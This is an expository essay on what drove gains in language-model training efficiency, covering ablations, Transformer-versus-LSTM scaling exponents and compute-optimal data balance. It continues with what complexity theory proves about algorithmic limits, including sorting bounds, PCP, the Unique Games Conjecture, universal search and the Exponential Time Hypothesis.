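Records of published models show roughly how much more efficient AI training has become, but not which changes were responsible. Researchers can find out by training models themselves and changing one component at a time. An ablation is an experiment that removes a component to measure its contribution. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (first posted in November 2025 and since revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT used ablations and other experiments to look for the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023.

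### Removing one component at a time

The researchers started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each test they swapped one component for an older one, retuned the learning rate (which sets how far the parameters move at each training step), and compared how much computation the two versions needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it does | Older alternative | Gain |
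|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a workable range | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers within a layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
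| RMSNorm | A simpler formula for normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule | Lowers the learning rate during training | Other schedules | Under 1.05× |

No single change gave a twofold gain, and the gains overlap. Multiplying them by the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with a Transformer gives a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the changes since 2017 to normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. The separate gains from these changes multiply to 3.55-fold, but the changes together gave only a 1.33-fold gain.

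Removing modern components one at a time could exaggerate their value, because the remaining parts may not suit the older replacements. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) instead added improvements to a plain model with about 50 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to do the same arithmetic on a GPU, together gave a 3.48-fold gain. This is close to 3.65, the product of their separate gains, so the overlap seen in removal experiments may come largely from the method.

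Some of the difference may also come from how the MIT group made the comparison. The 1.33-fold figure is based on curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs gives 2.7-fold, which is much closer to 3.55.

Three kinds of improvement were too hard to test at this size, so the group took estimates from other papers:

- about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token,
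- up to 3-fold for better data,
- about 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens.

Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. The estimate they set out to explain is 290 times larger.

### Why the gain from Transformers grows with scale

The ablations measured every gain on a very small model. Some gains may be scale-dependent, meaning that a method saves a larger proportion of the computation in larger models. A test at one small size would miss most of the value of such methods.

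The switch from LSTMs to Transformers was the most likely candidate. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones and can process all the tokens in a text at once during training.

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, on the same web text and with separately tuned learning rates. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell as a power of the computation used, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for Transformers with 2017-style components and 0.093 for modern Transformers. The LSTM exponent is clearly lower than the other two. The two Transformer exponents are nearly the same, so the components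 introduced since 2017 save about the same proportion of computation at every size.

A small difference in exponents has a large effect. Suppose the excess loss is A × C^(−a) for the old method and B × C^(−b) for the new one, where C is the computation used and b is larger than a. The new method matches the old one when it uses an amount of computation C′ such that

B × C′^(−b) = A × C^(−a).

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the gain:

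C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b).

Because a is smaller than b, the exponent 1 − a/b is positive and the gain grows with C. For LSTMs and 2017-style Transformers, the exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.089, or about 0.25, so increasing the LSTM's computation 1,000-fold makes the gain about 5.5 times larger.

We know how much computation developers spent on Transformers but not how much they would have spent on LSTMs, so we express the gain in terms of the Transformer's computation, C′. The gain grows as C′^(b/a − 1), where the exponent is about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in computation makes the gain 2.1 times larger. At 10¹⁵ operations, a 2017-style Transformer was about 5.9 times as efficient as an LSTM (7.9 divided by 1.33). Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² operations as the computation used for a notable model in 2023, which is about seven tenfold increases above 10¹⁵. At that scale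 the gain would be roughly 1,300-fold, even if nobody had improved the Transformer.

### Balancing model size against data

A developer with more computation can train a larger model, use more text, or both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation (C) between the two. Under their rule, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so ten times as much computation means 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text.

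In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated Kaplan's analysis with larger models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, they tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same amount of computation but a quarter of the text. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the small size of his models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of training.

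The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted shows what the error cost:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With the 2023 budget, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. Its excess loss is 0.09 from the limited size of the model plus 0.43 from the limited text, or about 0.53 before rounding. The best split is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, for which the two terms are 0.19 and 0.24, or 0.43 in total. With the better split, a developer could reach the higher loss of 0.53 with 3.7 times less computation.

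This gain also depends on scale. By the same formula, the two rules are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ operations, while at 10²⁵ the better split reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 46. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected the rule for two years partly because the mistake wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and only an expensive series of large runs could expose it. The 3.7-fold figure is based on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models it is unclear which rule they followed.

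### Adding up the gains at 2023 scale

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to estimate the total gain over an LSTM with the 2023 budget.

| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

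The 352-fold and 3.7-fold gains multiply to the 1,300-fold advantage of a Transformer with the right balance of size and data. The remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts models (twofold) and the newer components (1.3-fold). The first two gains account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms, and both depend on scale.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and tokenisers could explain much of the difference, as could many small improvements that nobody tested. The table leaves out data and tokenisers because the estimates for them are so uncertain. The 22,000 figure is itself a rough statistical estimate, so there is no reason to expect an exact match.

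The table may also undervalue mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which their advantage over ordinary Transformers grows with computation, though the estimates differ: 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. Using 7 instead of the table's 2 would raise the total to nearly 12,000-fold and make an even larger share of it scale-dependent.

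### Extrapolating from small models

The models in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight 2017-design GPUs. The largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures rely on extending the fitted lines to about 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI calls an extrapolation this long heroic, and notes that scale dependence might itself change with scale.

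The result is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held at its measured value, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain.

The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the Transformer's. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers but published little on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The LSTMs also learned from stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformers learned from 128, which may have put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. But even 128 tokens is very short, and Transformers may gain more than LSTMs from longer text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts methods for handling long texts among the most important improvements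 that the MIT experiments left out.

Other evidence supports the basic finding more strongly than the exact numbers. The Transformer exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group found with the same tokeniser. In 2021 Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers also scale better than LSTMs when modelling speech. But some studies of other designs and tasks have found little difference in exponents, so improvements to the exponent seem to be rare.

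The group ran no experiments on data, which contributed more than training recipes in Patel and Han's small-scale tests. The 2019 recipe in those tests already used a Transformer, so the 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes is consistent with the MIT finding that improvements to the Transformer since 2017 have been modest, at least in small models. The gains from better data may also depend on scale, possibly in the opposite direction. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering the training text helps at small scales, but that not filtering at all is best with enough computation.

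### The rate of progress depends on the reference

When an algorithm's efficiency gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method it is compared with. Suppose a developer trains a new model every year with the same algorithm, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, and 4.1 times as much computation as the year before, which is the historical growth rate for notable models. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at 2-fold (if that estimate holds at every scale).

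Statistical studies of published models can wrongly attribute an advantage that grows with scale to a stream of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a hypothetical case in which developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, without improving any algorithms. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold by 2025, the usual method would estimate algorithmic progress at 39% a year.

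A forecaster who multiplies growth in computation by growth in efficiency could count the same progress twice. With 4.1 times as much computation, a Transformer's excess loss falls by about 12%. An LSTM would need 6.7 times as much (4.1 × 1.63) for the same fall. Effective compute therefore grew 6.7-fold in LSTM terms, or 4.1-fold in Transformer terms. Applying the 6.7 to a Transformer's scaling curve would wrongly predict a fall of about 16%, because that curve already includes the benefit of the Transformer's better exponent.

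Developers with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than those at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations was perhaps 20-fold over about a decade. By comparison, Moore's law, the doubling of hardware performance every two years, gives a 32-fold gain over ten years.

Some evidence suggests faster progress at a fixed scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and attributes the fall to algorithmic progress. That is far more than the ablations would suggest, but training time also falls when code makes better use of the chips, and a count of operations doesn't include that gain.

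The cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks fell by a similar factor, from about $43,000 to $73 with a program called nanochat. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold fall into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from code tuned to the hardware and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess, but it shows that costs can fall a lot even if the learning algorithm contributes little.

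Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year even though training computation grew little. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### The same changes at two model sizes

Sanderson and colleagues had proposed a similar distinction before the MIT experiments. They call an improvement compute-dependent if its main benefit appears only with a lot of computation, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gave a 20-fold to 50-fold gain when it was introduced. The best earlier system for translating English into German had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, while a small Transformer did better with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. The MIT extrapolation gives a 77-fold gain for 2017, which is reasonably close to Sanderson and colleagues' estimate.

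They also tested several changes on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Classification | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
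| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares some of the stored numbers within a layer, mainly to make the finished model faster to run. Both did badly in the smaller model and had roughly no net effect in the larger one, as the classification predicts. But the combined gain from the changes classified as independent of scale fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, those changes would help little in frontier models.

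The table is weak evidence in any case. Sanderson and colleagues stopped training after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the paper's definition, its gain must then be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96.

### The computation needed to discover an improvement

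An improvement that helps only at large scale could still take little computation to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computation used in the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/300 of the 2023 compute budget in the MIT study. Nine innovations took a negligible amount because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without a full training run.

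Among the other innovations, the computation used for each discovery grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more on each discovery. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a limit equal to the computation that trained GPT-2.

These totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. But they could overstate how much computation a discovery requires, since researchers with less of it would probably have used it more carefully. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

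That conclusion gives each innovation equal weight, but the MIT results suggest that a few of them produced most of the gain, so the half of the innovations that a limit would have allowed could account for much more or much less than half of the total gain. A limit on training runs would affect how much innovations help as well as whether researchers discover them. Researchers could have invented the Transformer with a modest budget, but most of its estimated 1,300-fold advantage over LSTMs appears only in models trained with several hundred times as much computation.

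Some scale-dependent methods could be harder to find than the Transformer was. If a method does worse than the standard one in small models, as sparse attention did, researchers might never test it in a large one. Forethought argues that growing budgets make such methods easier to find, because their advantage eventually becomes too large to miss. For example, if the Transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin.

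## What complexity theory proves about the limits of algorithms

Unlike measurements of past gains, a lower bound can show whether another gain is possible, because it also covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. The standard example is the bound for sorting by comparison, and a small case illustrates the reasoning.

### The sorting bound

Suppose a registrar's program must sort three exams by size and can only compare two at a time. Three exams have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. Each comparison shows whether or not one exam is larger than the other, so two comparisons produce at most four different sequences of results. At least two of the six orders must then produce the same sequence. The program has no other information, so it returns the same answer for both orders and gets one of them wrong. It therefore needs a third comparison in the worst case.

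For n exams, the same counting gives the bound of log₂(n!) comparisons. At least half of the factors in n! are n/2 or more, and none exceeds n. It follows that

(n/2) log₂(n/2) ≤ log₂(n!) ≤ n log₂ n,

and both ends grow in proportion to n log n. For 1,000 exams the exact bound is 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no future method of this kind can improve its worst case by more than about 5%.

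A program can avoid the bound by sorting without comparisons. Each of the 1,000 exams clashes with between 0 and 999 others. To sort the exams by that number, the program can set up 1,000 numbered trays, put each exam in the tray that matches its number, and read the trays in order. This takes a few thousand steps and no comparisons. Every lower bound holds only for some model of what a program may do, and a better algorithm sometimes uses operations that the model excludes.

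The trivial lower bound, the time it takes to read the input, applies much more widely, and for many problems no one has proved a stronger one.

### More time solves more problems

Some problems provably need far longer than that. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve strictly more problems when given more time, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem. For example, programs can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no program can solve in n².

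The proof builds such a problem. The input is the text of a program, n characters long. The task is to run that program on its own text for up to about n³ steps, then answer yes if the program answered no, and no in every other case. Suppose a program Q could do this task in n² steps. Given its own text as input, Q would finish well within the limit, so the correct answer would be the opposite of Q's answer. Q would therefore be wrong about its own text, so no such program can exist. (The full proof pads the text with blanks to allow for the overhead of simulating one program with another.) This argument is called diagonalisation.

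By the same argument, some problems that can be solved in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, so better software can never solve them in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

The problem in the proof has no practical use, but a few familiar problems are just as hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. Any program that always correctly determines which side can force a win must therefore take exponential time as the board grows. Chess programs have still done very well because they play on a board of 64 squares and only have to beat their opponents.

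### Why strong lower bounds are rare

Timetabling, satisfiability and most other problems that people buy solvers for can be stated as problems in NP, and the proven lower bounds on their difficulty are far below what researchers believe is true. One measure of difficulty is the size of the circuit needed to solve a problem. A circuit works out a yes-or-no answer from n bits by combining them two at a time with gates such as AND and OR. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost every function of n bits needs about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. For 100 bits that is about 10²⁸ gates. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved a record lower bound for a specific function in NP, but it was only about 3.1n gates, or 310 for 100 bits.

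Limits on algorithms are hard to prove because a proof has to rule out every algorithm, including ones that work for reasons nobody understands. Lance Fortnow gives the example of neural networks in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that no setting of a network's weights lets it solve an NP-complete problem efficiently, and then show the same for every other kind of program.

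Researchers have also proved that certain styles of argument cannot settle whether P equals NP. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed that diagonalisation alone is not enough. A proof that P ≠ NP using only diagonalisation would still hold if all programs could consult the same outside source of answers, but with certain sources P and NP become equal. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another obstacle in 1994. A "natural" proof identifies an easily tested property that most functions have but no function with a small circuit has. Anyone could use that test to tell a strong cipher's output from random noise, so if strong ciphers exist, natural proofs can't show that P ≠ NP.

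Progress on arithmetic was almost as slow until late 2026. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, both expand into more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for an n × n matrix. But the best lower bound stayed at about n², the number of entries in the matrix, for decades, according to the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*.

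On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any polynomial in n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's bound, the stronger of the two, as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), where c is a constant. This was a theoretical breakthrough, but the bound is weak for matrices of ordinary size. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, it exceeds n³ only for matrices with more than 134 million rows.

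OpenAI followed a day later with a lower bound for matrix multiplication. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The earlier lower bound was n², the time needed to write down the answer. The proof shows that a faster method could be used to check lists for repeated entries with fewer operations than that task is known to need. Algorithms that OpenAI published in October come arbitrarily close to n^(9/4), so the growth rate cannot be improved further. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, mentions a rival claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. The two results are incompatible, and Lean has checked OpenAI's for circuits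 without division.

For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in Leiserson's example, the textbook method takes 68.7 billion multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied all the way down to single numbers, takes 13.8 billion. The new lower bound is 67 million, so it doesn't rule out a reduction of up to 1,024-fold from the textbook method at this size, but nobody knows how much of that is achievable.

Decades without a faster algorithm do not prove that none exists. For more than sixty years, the standard algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, took on the order of n log n steps for n samples. OpenAI has now cut this to about n√(log n) and proved a matching lower bound for linear circuits, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 times fewer steps before constant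 factors, which may well cancel the gain.

### What NP-hardness rules out

None of these results settles whether P and NP differ, which was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow explains that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so a bound on the circuits does not carry over to programs. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and rose to 96% after the result on the permanent. He is less sure than Fortnow that a proof is far away.

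If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time program for timetabling must fail on some instances, though perhaps only on ones that no university would produce. Every NP problem could still have a program that is fast on almost all inputs. Cryptography depends on the stronger assumption that some problems are hard on randomly chosen inputs.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential time can also mislead at realistic sizes. An algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is exponential, but at n = 10,000 it needs about 22,000 steps, while an n³ algorithm needs a trillion. The exponential algorithm stays faster up to about n = 31,000. Conversely, a proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, which is about 10³⁰ for an input of size two. Fortnow makes both points, and in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) he asks what anyone could do with P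 = NP, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do.

NP-hardness does not set a numerical limit on how much faster the next solver can be. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, yet its solvers became about 50 times faster on the same hardware over two decades.

### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through n stops, is NP-hard too. The classic worst-case guarantee comes from a 1962 method by Michael Held and Richard Karp, which takes on the order of n² × 2ⁿ steps, or more than 10¹⁸ for 49 cities. But George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson had already found the shortest tour of 49 American cities by hand in 1954, using linear programming. In 2006 a team that included Bixby solved an instance whose stops were 85,900 points on a computer chip. That instance, which took 136 years of processor time,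 has more than 10^386,000 possible tours.

Nobody can check that many tours, so a proof that one is shortest has to work without comparing them all. For example, if four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 1 km, discs with a radius of half a kilometre around each city touch but don't overlap. A tour has to reach the centre of every disc and leave again, so it covers at least 1 km inside each one and at least 4 km in total. The tour around the edge of the square is exactly 4 km long, so no other tour can be shorter.

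Linear programming finds the radii that give the best bound. Where cities form clusters, drawing rings around whole clusters improves the bound, since the trip must also enter and leave each cluster. Concorde, the program behind the 2006 result, adds many other cutting planes, and it branches when a gap remains.

This method suits real maps and chips but not other inputs. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong designed a map of 200 cities that takes Concorde several days to solve, more than a million times as long as an ordinary map of that size. The hard instances that the theory predicts do exist and can be small, but they seem to turn up rarely unless someone builds them on purpose.

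A user who doesn't need the exact optimum can handle much larger problems. For a map of 1,904,711 towns and cities around the world, Keld Helsgaun found a tour at most 0.05% longer than a proven lower bound.

### Limits on approximation

Settling for a nearly optimal answer does not always get around NP-hardness. For many problems, even guaranteeing a rough approximation is NP-hard. Most proofs of this kind rely on the PCP theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and colleagues completed in 1992. (PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof".)

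A finished exam timetable with no clashes is a proof that ten slots are enough. An inspector who checks only a few random pairs of exams would probably miss a single clash among thousands of pairs. The PCP theorem provides a way to rewrite any such proof, making it moderately longer, so that a purported proof of a false claim has errors almost everywhere. The inspector can then check it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof always passes, and a purported proof of a false claim fails at least half the time.

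Each possible inspection can be treated as a constraint on a few bits. If a ten-slot timetable exists, some string of bits satisfies all the constraints; otherwise, no string satisfies more than half. A program that could approximate the largest share of constraints any string can satisfy to within a factor smaller than two would therefore tell these cases apart and answer the original NP-complete question.

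In one version of satisfiability, each clause combines three variables, as in "x or y or not z", and fails for only one of their eight possible settings. Setting each variable by a coin toss therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies every clause, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than that unless P = NP.

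For many other problems, a gap remained between the guarantees algorithms could achieve and those proved to be NP-hard. Suppose the registrar wants to cancel as few exams as possible so that no clashes remain. A simple method finds two exams that clash, cancels both, and repeats. The pairs share no exams, and any solution must cancel at least one from each pair, so the method cancels at most twice the minimum. By 2018 researchers had proved only that beating a factor of about 1.41 is NP-hard, so a guarantee of, say, 1.5 seemed possible.

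In another problem, the registrar divides the exams between two sessions to separate as many clashing pairs as possible. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a method that guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. Proofs of hardness covered only guarantees above 94.1%.

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, would close both gaps if true. It concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 4, in which the numbers wrap around at some prime p, like hours on a clock. If one solution satisfies every equation, an algorithm can find it easily by guessing x₁ and using each equation to determine the next variable. This method fails when a few equations are wrong, because the errors spread. *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a version of the conjecture by the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. In this version, the conjecture is that for a large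 enough p, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even if 99% of them can hold at once.

OpenAI proved the conjecture on 6 October 2026, together with a version for Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the theorem as a polynomial-time translation from satisfiability to systems of equations. It turns a satisfiable formula into a system in which nearly all the equations can hold together, and an unsatisfiable one into a system in which almost none can. This works for any fixed thresholds for "nearly all" and "almost none".

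As a result, the simple methods give the best possible guarantees. Guaranteeing better than twice the minimum number of cancellations is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing more than 87.8% for the two sessions. The same holds for many problems to which researchers apply semidefinite programming, the extension of linear programming that Goemans and Williamson used. According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI also proved the main applications directly, without relying on the conjecture.

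Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) named both the Unique Games Conjecture and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis as assumptions that might not be true. In October 2026, one was proved and the other was disproved. A forecaster who relies on an unproved limit can't tell in advance whether it will be proved or disproved.

These thresholds rule out better guarantees, but a program may still do much better than 87.8% on every exam schedule it ever sees.

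### Problems with no fastest algorithm

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no best algorithm. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a faster one, and the improvement can be as large as we like. For one such problem, if a program takes t steps, another takes only log₂ t steps on all but a finite number of inputs. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

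Blum's construction goes through a list of all possible programs and ensures that any program that is too fast gives a wrong answer somewhere. To find the correct answer for a new input, a program has to simulate the programs on the list, and those near the top take by far the longest. A programmer who already knew what happens to the first ten could store that in a small table and skip those simulations. A table for the first hundred would save even more time. Each table is finite, so a program containing it exists, but there is no general method for working out what the table should contain.

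In such a case, software improvement has no endpoint, even in principle. But the number of steps on any particular input can't keep falling forever, so each faster program must begin to outperform the previous one only on larger inputs. Nobody has found a problem of practical interest that behaves like this. Matrix multiplication resembles it slightly, because its algorithms approach the exponent 9/4 in an endless series but can never get below it.

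### Universal search

Leonid Levin proved in 1973 that if a computer can quickly check proposed solutions to a problem, one known algorithm finds solutions as fast as any other, up to a constant factor.

Universal search runs every possible program at once. The first on the list gets half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Whenever a program produces an answer, the algorithm checks it and stops if it is correct. If the third program would find and check a solution in 1,000 steps on its own, universal search needs at most about 8,000 steps, plus overhead. In general, waiting for program number k multiplies the running time by 2ᵏ. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the input, so it is left out of big-O notation.

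This factor makes the algorithm impractical. If programs get time according to their length, a program of only 100 bytes (800 bits) gets roughly 1/2⁸⁰⁰ of the time, which slows it down by a factor of about 10²⁴⁰. Computer scientists call an algorithm galactic if it is fastest only on inputs too large ever to occur, and universal search is an extreme case. If P = NP, then universal search, known since 1973, already finds solutions to every solvable satisfiability problem in polynomial time, but it is too slow to use.

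For problems whose answers can be checked quickly, then, algorithms reached the best possible growth rate half a century ago, and all later progress has been in the constant factor. This doesn't conflict with Blum's theorem, because answers to his problems can't be checked quickly.

In 2002, Marcus Hutter cut the factor to about five for programs whose correctness and speed can be formally proved. His method first searches through all proofs for a faster program, and this search adds a fixed delay that would be astronomically long for any interesting problem.

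In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published another optimal algorithm of unknown speed, for the practical problem of finding the cheapest set of cables that connects a group of buildings (the minimum spanning tree problem). It searches by brute force for the best way to handle very small pieces of the network. They proved that no method based on comparing costs could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine their algorithm's growth rate. Aaronson reports that in November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the network, and that its main ideas came from GPT-6.2 Astra. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, the 2002 algorithm must have the same growth rate.

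## The 2026 disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the new linear programming algorithm

Nobody can prove strong lower bounds for timetabling or satisfiability, so researchers have derived them from assumptions, most often the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which was disproved in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI released a linear programming algorithm that theorists had sought for decades. Both results concern the worst case, and it is not at all clear that either will make a solver faster.

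### The hypothesis and its strong form

3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which every clause has three variables, as in "x or y or not z". Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. By 2026, better algorithms had cut this to about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvements have a limit. Their hypothesis, ETH, states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. Under ETH, researchers might get from 1.307ⁿ to 1.2ⁿ or 1.1ⁿ, but they could not get arbitrarily close to 1ⁿ. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) covers k-SAT, in which clauses have up to k variables. It states that for any base c below 2, even 1.99, there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in cⁿ steps. Under SETH, brute force is close to the best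 possible method once the clauses are long enough.

ETH implied limits for other problems because 3-SAT can be translated into them. For example, a program can turn any 3-SAT formula into an exam timetabling problem with three slots that has a timetable without clashes exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The number of exams is proportional to s, the formula's number of variables plus clauses. A timetabling algorithm that took only 2^√n steps for n exams would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^√s steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

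One more step is necessary, because a formula with 100 variables can have over a million different clauses, which would make s far larger than n. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane proved the sparsification lemma, which replaces one formula with a list of formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. The list has at most 2^(δn) entries, for any δ > 0, so a fast algorithm for formulas with few clauses gives a fast one for all formulas. Under ETH, therefore, three-slot timetabling has no algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n.

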